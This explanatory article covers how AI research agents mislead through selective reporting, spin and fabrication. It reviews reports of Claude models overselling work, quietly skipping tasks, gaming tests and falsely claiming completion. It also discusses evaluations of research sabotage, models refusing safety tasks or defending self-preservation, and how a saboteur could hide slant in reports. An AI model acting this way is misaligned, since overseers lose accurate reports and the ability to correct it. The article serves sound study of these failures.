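# Misleading write-ups and selective reporting by AI research assistants

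## What makes a research write-up misleading

A research write-up is any document that reports research to a reader who did not do it, whether a journal paper, an internal memo or a single paragraph in a chat window. Until recently, people wrote nearly all write-ups, usually about experiments they had run themselves. AI systems now also run experiments and write them up. A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments over many steps and reports the results with little or no human help. In practice it is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with permission to write code, run it and read the output.

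A write-up by an AI research assistant can mislead by reporting a wrong number. It can also mislead with accurate numbers if the assistant reports only the best of ten runs, leaves out failed tests, or describes a small and doubtful improvement as a large one. Scientists have long complained about these faults in each other's papers and have names for most of them. The faults matter more in research on AI safety, where a reader may be deciding whether to rely on a safeguard and could be led to trust one that doesn't work.

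A write-up is misleading, whether or not its author intended it, if a competent reader who has only the write-up would reach different conclusions about the question under study than one who has gone through the whole run record. The run record is the code, logs, output files and transcript that show what an agent did.

### From the experiment to the summary

The results of an experiment usually pass through four documents before they reach the person who acts on them: an output file, a results table, a paper and a summary. Each is meant to be shorter than the one before, because a reader who wanted everything would have to repeat the work. So at each step, a person or a piece of code decides what to leave out.

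An experiment leaves a record only if the agent's code writes one. A crashed run may leave nothing, and a second run may overwrite the first under the same file name. Choices the agent made before the run are just as easy to lose. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that automate research from idea to finished paper. Both occasionally made their own synthetic datasets, or subsampled the data they were given, without saying so in the papers they wrote. Readers would assume the reported scores were measured on the original dataset.

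An agent's working directory can hold thousands of numbers, of which the results table keeps perhaps twenty, averaged, rounded and labelled. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numbers in agent-written science papers back to the agents' own files. One sentence gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The output file held 0.87487 under a matching name, so the number had only been rounded. Another sentence gave 0.1000 as a model's result. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, and the human annotators judged that the number did not belong to the reported result.

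Both systems that Luo and colleagues examined chose which experiments to report using an internal score that included results on the test set, the data held back for the final measurement. The systems therefore favoured experiments with strong test results even when the training or validation results were weak. A test set used this way no longer gives an unbiased measurement, because experiments that score well on it by luck are more likely to be reported.

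When writing up results, the author chooses which row of a table to discuss, which hypothesis to present as the one tested, how confident to sound and which limitations to mention. The text may focus on one row of a twenty-row table and leave the full table in an appendix. When someone then condenses the ten-page paper into a hundred-word summary, they keep the main finding. They may be tempted to cut the number of failed attempts, the size of the error bars and the fact that all the models were small, because the summary reads well without them.

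Although readers can sometimes reconstruct the table from the paper, they cannot use the summary to recover the runs it leaves out.

### Why many readers stop at the summary

Companies that build AI systems now use agents heavily in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. Running time is a loose measure of research done, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. People also stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Still, agent use rose between January and August in every research phase the company tracked, including "Communicate", which covers findings, status and decisions.

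The work people have kept is mostly judging. OpenAI stresses that its staff still decide which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that people are still better, for now, at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. Outside evidence also suggests that agents have not displaced the researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, that staff use the models mainly as assistants.

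It is hard to judge agents' results without reading their work, and they produce too much to read. At three agent-workdays per human workday, a team that tried to follow everything its agents did would have little time for anything else. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has already happened inside the company. A manager who oversees several such teams is even further from the work. As Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, the people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files, yet they use the report to decide whether to fund a direction, adopt a method or publish.

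### Names for the faults

Several of the terms below depend on statistical significance. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no true effect. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. At that threshold, about one in twenty tests of an effect that does not exist will come out significant by chance.

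The examples in the table all come from an imaginary study of whether a training method makes a language model deceive less.

| Practice | Definition | Example | Does it need a false statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Reporting a result that no experiment produced | A deception rate for a model that the agent never tested | Yes |
| Misattribution | Reporting a real number as the result of an experiment, metric or run that did not produce it | The rate from the best run, given as the average of ten runs | Yes |
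| Overclaiming | Stating a conclusion that is broader or more certain than the evidence supports | "The method makes models honest", after one test on one model | It needs an unsupported one, which may happen to be true |
| Hypothesising after the results are known | Presenting an idea that came from the data as if it had guided the experiment | A hypothesis about negotiation, added once the negotiation test had come out well | Only if the author claims to have predicted the result |
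| P-hacking | Trying several analyses of the same data and reporting the one that gives a statistically significant result | Excluding short conversations, then long ones, until p drops below 0.05 | No |
| Selective reporting, or cherry-picking | Reporting some results and leaving out others because of how they came out | One favourable test out of twenty | No |
| Omitted caveats | Leaving out a limitation that would change how far a reader trusts or applies the result | No mention that all the conversations followed a script | No |
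| Spin | Wording that makes a result look stronger or more favourable than the reported data justify | "A promising trend", for a difference of 0.2 points | No |

The last column matters most for anyone who has to catch these faults. A checker with the run record can find the particular sentence that contains a fabricated or misattributed number. Checking a selective report line by line won't reveal the fault, because every line is true and the problem is what was left out. The paper alone may give no hint that the missing material existed.

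Intent is not part of any of the definitions. A write-up can misattribute a number because of a bug in a plotting script, and the possible motives of an AI system are a separate question. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent submissions by hand, they marked numbers with no source in the files as "not found". They did not treat this as proof of fabrication, because an agent may have computed a value without saving it. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. The sample comes from a single benchmark, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason not to assume that a wrong number was invented.

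The categories also overlap. P-hacking misleads only when combined with selective reporting. An author who tries fifteen analyses and reports them all has explored the data, and the reader can see that one of the fifteen worked.

### A worked example with no true effect

Suppose a company asks an AI assistant whether a new training method makes its language models deceive less. The assistant has five deception tests, one of them a simulated negotiation, and four models of different sizes, which gives 20 comparisons. In each, the assistant measures the share of conversations in which the model lies, with and without the method.

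The method has no effect, so the true deception rate is 30% in every setting. Each measurement varies around this rate by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds land between 28% and 32%. The difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. If the assistant tests only for a drop in deception, a drop of about 4.7 points or more will count as significant at the 5% level.

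Any one comparison has a 95% chance of correctly turning up nothing. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all 20 turn up nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, and therefore

P(at least one significant result) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

For k independent tests at significance level α, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. With 20 tests at the 5% level, the assistant has roughly a 64% chance of finding at least one "success" for a useless method, and on average it will find one. If it tested for changes in either direction, half of the false positives would be increases in deception, and the chance of at least one significant fall would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The chance is also lower when comparisons share a model or a baseline run, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If all 20 were copies of the same comparison, it would be 5%.

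Suppose one comparison does favor the method. In the negotiation test on the largest model, the deception rate falls 5.3 points, from 31.5% without the method to 26.2% with it (p = 0.03). The assistant sensibly repeats the comparison. It trains the largest model ten more times with the method, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and once more without the method.

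The ten runs are equally good, and any difference between them is luck. The best of ten is nevertheless not a typical run. For n independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected distance of the best one from the true value, in standard deviations, is

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, Φ is its cumulative distribution function, and the integral runs over all values of x. For n = 10 this comes to about 1.54. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best run will on average be about 3 points better than the truth, and the assistant can report a rate near 27% for a method that left the rate at 30%. With five runs the expected gain is 2.3 points, and with a hundred it is 5.

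The gain arises because the assistant took the best of ten runs of the method but ran the baseline only once. If it had also taken the best of ten baseline runs, the two biases would cancel on average. Since the method is no better than the baseline, each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest. Ten of them used the method, so the chance that the best of those ten beats the baseline run is 10/11, or about 91%.

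Suppose that the rest of the data also fall about where chance would put them. Over all 20 comparisons the average rate is 29.9% with the method and 30.1% without it. The ten repeat runs average 30.1%, the best of them at 27.0%, and the new baseline run gives 30.0%. The assistant could write this up completely:

> We compared deception rates with and without the method in 20 settings. The average was 29.9% with it and 30.1% without it. The only significant difference was in the negotiation test on the largest model, where the rate was 26.2% with the method and 31.5% without it (p = 0.03). Twenty tests of a useless method would yield about one such result by chance, and we had not singled this one out beforehand. The difference disappeared when we repeated the test. The rate averaged 30.1% over ten further runs with the method and was 30.0% in a new run without it. We found no evidence that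 the method reduces deception, though we could have missed an average reduction of about one point.

A reader would conclude that the method does not work, or works too weakly to matter, and would drop it or pay for a larger test. A selective version of the same data is much shorter:

> In the negotiation test, our largest model's deception rate was 26.2% with the method and 31.5% without it (p = 0.03). In a repeat run with a new random seed, the rates were 27.0% and 30.0%.

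A reader of this write-up would conclude that the assistant found an effect of three to five points and then replicated it. Every statement in it is true, but it omits nineteen comparisons and nine repeat runs. The one repeat it reports, which should reassure the reader, had the most favorable result of the ten. A small change would make the write-up false. For example, calling 27.0% the average of the repeat runs would be misattribution.

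Spin needs no missing numbers at all:

> Results across 20 settings show a promising trend towards honesty (29.9% deception against 30.1%). The largest drop came in negotiation, where the stakes are highest. There, our largest model deceived significantly less (26.2% against 31.5%, p = 0.03). Ten repeat runs reached rates as low as 27.0%, and their average of 30.1% leaves room for tuning.

A hurried reader would conclude that the method works unevenly and deserves more investment. The write-up gives a careful reader enough information to disagree, because a 0.2-point difference is negligible given this much noise and the repeat runs average no better than the baseline. Spin therefore does more damage when readers have less time.

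The version without caveats has the most sober tone of the misleading three:

> We compared deception rates with and without the method in 20 settings. The average was 29.9% with it and 30.1% without it. In the negotiation test on the largest model, the rate was significantly lower with the method, at 26.2% against 31.5% (p = 0.03).

A reader would probably conclude from this that the method has no general effect but helps large models in negotiations, and the company might well switch it on there. The text leaves out the warning about chance, the admission that nobody had chosen this comparison in advance, and the failed repeats. Omitting the repeats is also selective reporting. A statistician who noticed the number 20 would be suspicious, but most managers would not. The admission that the overall average barely moved may even make the author look scrupulous.

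### A few flexible choices in a single study

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed in *False-Positive Psychology* that a few ordinary choices within one study can raise the chance of a false positive nearly as much as twenty comparisons do. They simulated experiments with no true effect by drawing every observation from a normal distribution, usually with two groups of 20 observations each. They then gave an imaginary researcher some freedom in the analysis and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave p < 0.05. Each figure comes from 15,000 simulated samples.

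| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the one planned test | 5% (nominal) |
| Test either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Analyse with or without gender as a factor | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Combine the choice of outcome with the extra observations | 14.4% |
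| Combine those two with the choice about gender | 30.9% |
| Combine all four | 60.7% |

It would take about 18 independent tests to reach 60.7% by the formula from the worked example. No single choice in the table looks like misconduct, and a researcher could defend each to a colleague. Some habits are more harmful than they seem. For example, a researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests again after adding each observation per group, and stops on reaching significance or 50 per group will find a false effect 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues thought their estimates might be too low, since real researchers have other choices, such as which participants to exclude.

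These figures describe what happens when a researcher uses the freedoms on an effect that does not exist. They do not measure how many published findings are false, which also depends on how often researchers use the freedoms and how often their hypotheses are true. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles cited the simulation as if it had shown a high rate of false positives in the psychological literature.

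Human researchers run out of participants, money and patience, which limits how many analyses they try. An AI agent has fewer such limits. Anthropic observes that running an experiment and producing a result now take almost no human time, though they still use computing power. If an agent makes a hundred independent comparisons where no true effect exists, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 99.4%.

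Simmons and colleagues also ran real experiments, and one of them is a human counterpart to the four write-ups above. In the short report, 20 students listened to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were 20.1 years old on average, against 21.5 for the others (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's date of birth, so the finding must be false, even though everything in the report had happened. The complete report adds that there were 34 students and a third song, and that the researchers had collected about a dozen measures, including political orientation and the square root of 100. They had also checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and was not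 significant (p = 0.33).

The short report met the journal standards of the time, and its authors judged that the complete one would be nearly impossible to publish. They proposed requiring authors to decide on a stopping rule in advance and report it, list every variable and condition, and give results both with and without any exclusions or adjustments. This reasoning bears directly on the last column of the table of practices. Under these rules, an author who used three songs and listed only two would be making a false statement that could end a career, rather than just omitting something.

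Simmons and colleagues conceded that the rule would not reveal whole experiments that an author had left unpublished. It also would not stop an author who was willing to lie, though they thought most researchers were not. In their account, people who face an ambiguous choice and want a significant result tend to pick the option that yields one, and then sincerely believe it was the right option.

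## Why an AI assistant might slant a report

Simmons and colleagues traced the slant in human research to researchers' desire for a significant result. An AI assistant has no career to advance, so a slanted report from one needs another explanation. The assistant may have made a simple error, picked up a habit from graders who reward work that looks successful, told a hopeful user what the user wanted to hear, or sabotaged the research on purpose. The remedy depends on the cause, since closer proofreading would fix many errors but do little about sabotage.

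### Four explanations and what they predict

The assistant in the worked example tested a useless training method in 20 settings, then reported only the negotiation test and the best of ten repeat runs. It could have left out the rest by accident. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and after hours of work the nine worse runs may have dropped out of it. Such accidents should make a result look worse about as often as they make it look better, but they can still add up to a favourable slant if the assistant looks for bugs only when a result looks bad.

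An AI assistant might slant a report out of a habit learned in training. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. If it gives the same score to finished work and work that only looks finished, the model can learn to produce the second kind, which takes less effort.

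*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as excessive agreement with the user's preferences, even when this compromises accuracy, safety or ethics. How a sycophantic assistant slants a report therefore depends on the user. It would lead with the negotiation test for a manager who hoped the method worked, and with the flat overall average for one who wanted to cancel the project.

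In research sabotage, an AI system deliberately corrupts research to serve its own aims. It might oversell a useless safeguard or hide evidence that a good one works.

| Explanation | Direction of the distortion | Safety research compared with other research | When someone asks directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Either way | No difference at equal difficulty | The model corrects the mistake if it can see it |
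| Habit learned from graders | Towards success at the assigned task | Worse wherever results are hard to check, as in much safety research | The model usually admits the problem |
| Sycophancy | Towards what the user hopes for | Differs only if users' hopes differ | The answer follows the tone of the question |
| Research sabotage | Towards the model's aim, even if the work then looks like a failure | Concentrated in research that threatens the aim | The model denies the problem or offers an innocent explanation |

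Any of the four causes could have produced the selective report in the worked example. Changing one condition at a time would help tell them apart. If the report turns negative when the manager says she hopes the method fails, the likely cause is sycophancy. If the slant disappears when the same figures describe typing errors instead of deception, sabotage becomes more plausible. The model's own answers to questions about the report are weaker evidence, because a sycophantic model may confess to a fault that isn't there if the question implies one.

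### A trained habit of looking successful

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, that AI assistants slant their reports out of a habit learned in training. He had mostly been using two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and he often let them run on their own for long periods. By his account, they oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He said they often cheated on very difficult tasks and didn't make this clear in their reports.

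In one of his small research projects, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot work out that B is A. Opus often skipped substantial parts of the project, or did less than he had asked, without noting this in its output. In another case, he asked it to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new functions but left the program running on the old ones, and the existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. It described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. The description was accurate, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the program had been converted.

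The models usually admitted such things once Greenblatt asked. Opus 4.5 acknowledged that it had not done the conversion. Another time, an AI built a set of questions that were supposed to require several steps of reasoning but revealed one of the intermediate answers. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw, then identified it as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. He also wasted time on a merger of several competing solutions because the model that merged them had not mentioned that one got its high score by cheating. It told him immediately when he asked.

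Greenblatt found that having a second AI review the work helped, particularly when he told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions, but the write-ups misled reviewers too. Some reviewers believed that an agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even after he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. Agents that left out part of a task would call the omission future work or a documented limitation, or claim time constraints that did not exist, and reviewers often accepted the excuse. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so a good review could be a poor sign of progress. Greenblatt estimated that prompts and checks he had tailored to particular problems solved roughly 80% of one and 50% of another.

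Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model tries to appear to have performed well across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He blames it mainly on reinforcement learning with graders who cannot check the work properly. The omissions fit this explanation, since the models typically skipped the harder parts of a task, where an attempt might have failed visibly and no program could easily verify the result. He guesses that training had rewarded them for leaving such parts out and not mentioning it. He doubts that they had a coherent hidden goal or meant to sabotage anything, and thinks much of the behaviour comes from a jumble of tendencies that had scored well in training.

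The models' readiness to admit gaps also counts against sabotage, because a saboteur would have reason to deny them. The models did not always admit gaps, though. Greenblatt writes that he had not seen an Anthropic model lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, but when he required agents to state that they had completed the task thoroughly before they could stop, they sometimes printed the statement when it was false.

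His account is one user's experience and includes few counts, and he thinks his unusual way of working makes the problems both more common and more visible. He also cannot always tell a bad habit from a lack of ability. Developers' own tests suggest the behaviour is not limited to his work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic and OpenAI for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

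If weak grading causes the habit, the habit should do the most harm in fields where grading is weakest. Greenblatt thought that in April 2026 it hurt safety work only modestly more than work on making models more capable, but he expected the gap to widen. Companies have commercial reasons to fix faults their customers run into, and those fixes may not carry over to research whose quality even experts dispute.

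He gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for the newer models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling, and he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

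### The argument for suspecting sabotage

The sabotage argument assumes a model has an aim its developers would remove if they found it, such as preserving its present values. Safety research threatens that aim because developers use it to find and correct such aims. Companies are now giving part of this research to models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a model could use this work to weaken safety guardrails, add subtle bugs to oversight tools or poison the training data of its successors.

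Tampering with code or data leaves evidence, however. The bug stays in the code, the altered number doesn't match the output file, and anyone who reruns the experiment gets a different answer. A model would leave none of this evidence if it ran the experiment honestly and slanted only the report, which may be all that the people deciding what to do next read. It could choose which result to put first, which failed run to leave out, and whether to call a small effect promising.

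It would also have a ready excuse, because ordinary AI write-ups overclaim so often. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 is a saboteur, that saboteurs leave out failed runs 90% of the time, and that agents with no such aim do so 30% of the time out of sloppiness. If an agent has left out a failed run, the probability that it is a saboteur is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.3) ≈ 0.003,

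or 0.3%. Now suppose that saboteurs alter data instead, again 90% of the time, and that other agents do this only once in 1,000 projects. The same calculation gives 47%. Anyone who discovered altered data would have good reason to investigate the agent. Anyone who noticed a missing run would probably just ask the agent to add it.

This cover works better for overselling than for underselling, because AI assistants tend to oversell. A saboteur could exaggerate the merits of a weak safeguard without attracting attention, whereas a report that talked down a good one would look odd. A company that believed the exaggeration might rely on a monitor that catches little, or release a model after a test that should have stopped the release, and the saboteur's aim would then be harder to thwart. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and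 colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors who knew they were looking for sabotage still mostly failed to tell projects sabotaged by a human expert from honest ones.

A sceptic can object that all this requires an aim that persists and stays hidden. A project may take hundreds of sessions, and a model normally begins each one with no memory of the last beyond its notes. The same aim would have to reappear every time without ever showing in tests, in answers to direct questions or in the reasoning that many models write down before they act. But the aim could persist without memory if training had built it into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Every copy would then have the aim from the start and could act on it without coordinating with the others.

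Even a mild aversion to one line of research would be enough reason for an assistant to slant a report. Greenblatt had heard that an earlier Anthropic model sometimes invented bad reasons for dismissing a safety research agenda, apparently because it disliked the agenda, but a quick attempt to reproduce this with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 failed. Hiding the slant would be harder because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, current models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or misbehave in obvious ways. This makes hidden sabotage by today's models unlikely, but it is less reassuring about more capable ones.

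Other researchers can also repeat the work. A second team that reran the negotiation test from the worked example would find no effect, which would discredit the claim. This objection is strong when the claim is a number that anyone can measure again, but weaker when the numbers are right and their interpretation is slanted. A second team could reproduce a model's score on an honesty test exactly and still not know whether the test measures honesty. Repeating the work also takes time, and a company may act on the first report before the second is finished. If the second team has the same model write up its results, it may get the same slant.

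### Tests for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers simulated a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, working as a research assistant inside the company. Sonnet 4.5 also served as the evaluator, playing the human user and making up the tools' output. It could rewind a conversation and try another approach, for instance after a refusal.

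In each scenario, the researchers asked the tested model to help monitor, change or improve an AI system, and left it ways to do the job badly. The tasks included generating training data, choosing monitors for live traffic and summarising the results of training experiments. For the safety-related scenarios, they picked goals that might provoke resistance, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. They also varied whether the tested model worked alone or with a user. The main comparison used five sets of scenarios.

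| Set of scenarios | Goal of the research | System under study | Did the evaluator have instructions to look for misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Safety-related | The tested model itself | Yes |
| Safety research, no threat | Safety-related | A different model | Yes |
| General research | Ordinary, such as better mathematics | The tested model itself | Yes |
| General research, no pressure | Ordinary | The tested model itself | No |
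| General research, no pressure, no threat | Ordinary | A different model | No |

A model that sabotaged research to protect itself should do so more often when it was the system under study, while a model that objected to safety research in general should sabotage research more often when the goal was safety-related.

An LLM judge, a language model that grades transcripts, flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage, and the human reviewers confirmed none of them. Most of the flagged models had taken a poor course of action but given a reasonable justification for it. The paper's main text describes all the flagged cases as false positives, although according to a figure caption the reviewers read only a subset. The judge might also have missed a subtly slanted summary, since the researchers had no confirmed examples to tune it with. Reading the flagged conversations could not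 reveal any that it missed.

The tests did produce many open refusals. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined the safety-related tasks and were much more willing to do the general ones, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused far less often. In some refusals, the model defended the behaviour that the research was meant to reduce, for example by calling self-preservation legitimate in certain circumstances. In others, it argued that an AI system should not help to train itself without proper human oversight. Even so, the overall refusal rate was the same whether the model was studying itself or another system.

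Souly and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice outside the tests, while helping with AISI's own research. It declined to format descriptions of their scenarios. It also declined to help edit transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use, and agreed only after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered. These models treat some safety research differently, as the sabotage explanation predicts, but they objected openly. The partial exception was that, when working alone, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often marked a task as complete without attempting it, perhaps because the tool for doing so was their only way to end the conversation.

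If reviewers find no sabotage in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. For 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%. It covers only sabotage that the reviewers could recognise, and it applies to real work only if the model behaves the same way there. A model that could detect tests, and sabotaged research only when it predicted that it would not be caught, would pass every test.

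Souly and colleagues therefore checked whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. They barely could on ordinary coding tasks, where the best model was right 62% of the time and guessing would give 50%. They did better with the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were much higher than in everyday work. The early Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Models that mentioned a test often went on to treat the scenario as real, so they didn't necessarily believe they were being tested. The null result is decent evidence against a model that sabotages any project it dislikes, but weak evidence against one that waits for a safe opportunity.

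UK AISI's follow-up study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues), tested four newer Claude models with Anthropic's cooperation: Mythos Preview, an early version of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The study again gave the models chances to sabotage research unprompted, and added a test in which the model takes over a conversation where sabotage is already under way. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026), no model sabotaged research unprompted. Mythos Preview continued the existing sabotage 7% of the time, with a 65% discrepancy between its reasoning and its output. When asked, all four models classified every take-over transcript as a test, so it is hard to know what the 7% implies about real work.

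Opus 4.6 is also one of the two models that Greenblatt accuses of overselling their work. If a model exaggerates its progress but does not sabotage safety research when given the chance, his explanation fits better than a hidden aim does.

Kumarage and colleagues, who work at Amazon, report much higher rates of what they call strategic research sabotage, one of seven categories in their April 2026 taxonomy of AI risks. The category includes "result manipulation", in which a model subtly alters findings or analyses to play down risks, exaggerate safety or bias conclusions in its favour. One sign they list is that the model selectively emphasises favourable results while technically reporting all the data, which is a form of spin. Two further subcategories cover strategic omissions and the corruption of evaluation methods.

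Kumarage and colleagues gave 150 written scenarios from this category to 11 open-weight models. An LLM judge used checklists to look for signs of risky behavior in each response and the reasoning behind it. The more telling signs carried more weight, and a response counted as risky if the signs present made up more than 30% of the total weight. The share of risky responses ranged from 9.3% for GLM-5 to 61.3% for Qwen3-235B. The researchers don't give a separate rate for result manipulation.

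The figures do not show that any of these models was pursuing an aim of its own. The scenarios gave the models reasons to behave badly, and each called for a single written reply, with no experiment to run. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a strategic choice from an association learned in training, so a sloppy or sycophantic model could also cross the threshold. GLM-5's rate across all seven categories fell from 48.2% with a threshold of 10% to 2.9% with a threshold of 50%. AISI's reviewers cleared a model if it had a reasonable explanation, whereas the checklists only gave ambiguous signs somewhat less weight. The two sets of tests also had no models in common.

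### False confidence without bad intent

AI-written safety research could mislead a company even if no model sabotaged anything. Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at AISI, set sabotage aside and consider how a company would decide that its next model is safe. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much the stand-ins reveal and combine many results into an overall safety assessment.

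Bowkis and colleagues call such work hard to supervise, because there is no clear standard for a good answer and people judge answers in systematically flawed ways. Agents that learn from those judgements will learn the flaws too. Training also tends to remove the mistakes that human reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Reviewers might not even think to look for some of the remaining mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

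Agents built from the same model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Over a large body of research, these would not cancel out as independent mistakes partly would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). All ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave.

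Again, some invented numbers help. A reader begins at even odds, and each paper, taken by itself, doubles the odds that the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds reach 2¹⁰ or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless and the reader is back at 50%. The probability is then

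0.9 × 1/1,025 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%, some fifty times higher. More papers built on the same assumption would not help, because the second term stays at 5% however many there are. A shared slant has a similar effect. If every assistant slightly understates its doubts, a manager who averages a hundred reports gets rid of the noise and keeps the optimism.

This argument is so far hypothetical. Bowkis and colleagues cite errors in individual AI outputs, but no overall safety assessment that has failed in this way. Human researchers also share assumptions, and science has often recovered when those were wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety research may not have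 time to recover, because a company could rely on a mistaken assessment and release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. This worry is strongest for very capable models, since developers can usually survive an error with a weaker one and learn from it.

Readers could also protect themselves by giving less weight to AI-written research. The main harm would then be wasted effort, with less risk of false confidence. Whether this works depends on how they discount the papers. Suppose the reader in the example trusts each paper so little that it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Ten papers then bring the odds to about 6 to 1 against scheming, or a 14% chance of scheming, which is more cautious than the 5% above. But a hundred papers would bring them to roughly 80 million to 1, and agents can write a hundred papers quickly. The reader would have to cap the combined weight of all the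 papers, which requires some idea of which assumptions the papers share.

Researchers can measure part of the problem, for instance by checking which kinds of situation their tests have covered. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. It describes automated researchers working on ten known alignment failures, with public benchmarks and automated auditing tools to measure their progress. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, the paper warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It adds that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model would misbehave in real use, so someone still has to judge how far to trust a good score.

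## How often human researchers report selectively

An AI assistant that leaves out failed runs may only be doing what its users would have done. To find out whether it is worse than they are, we need to know how common the practice is among human scientists (the base rate). Researchers have estimated base rates for such practices by asking scientists about their own conduct and by comparing papers with independent records of the same studies.

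Surveys suggest that many scientists leave things out of their papers, though few make up data. Comparisons of papers with study records seem to show a worse problem, particularly for studies whose results disappointed the researchers.

### What scientists admit

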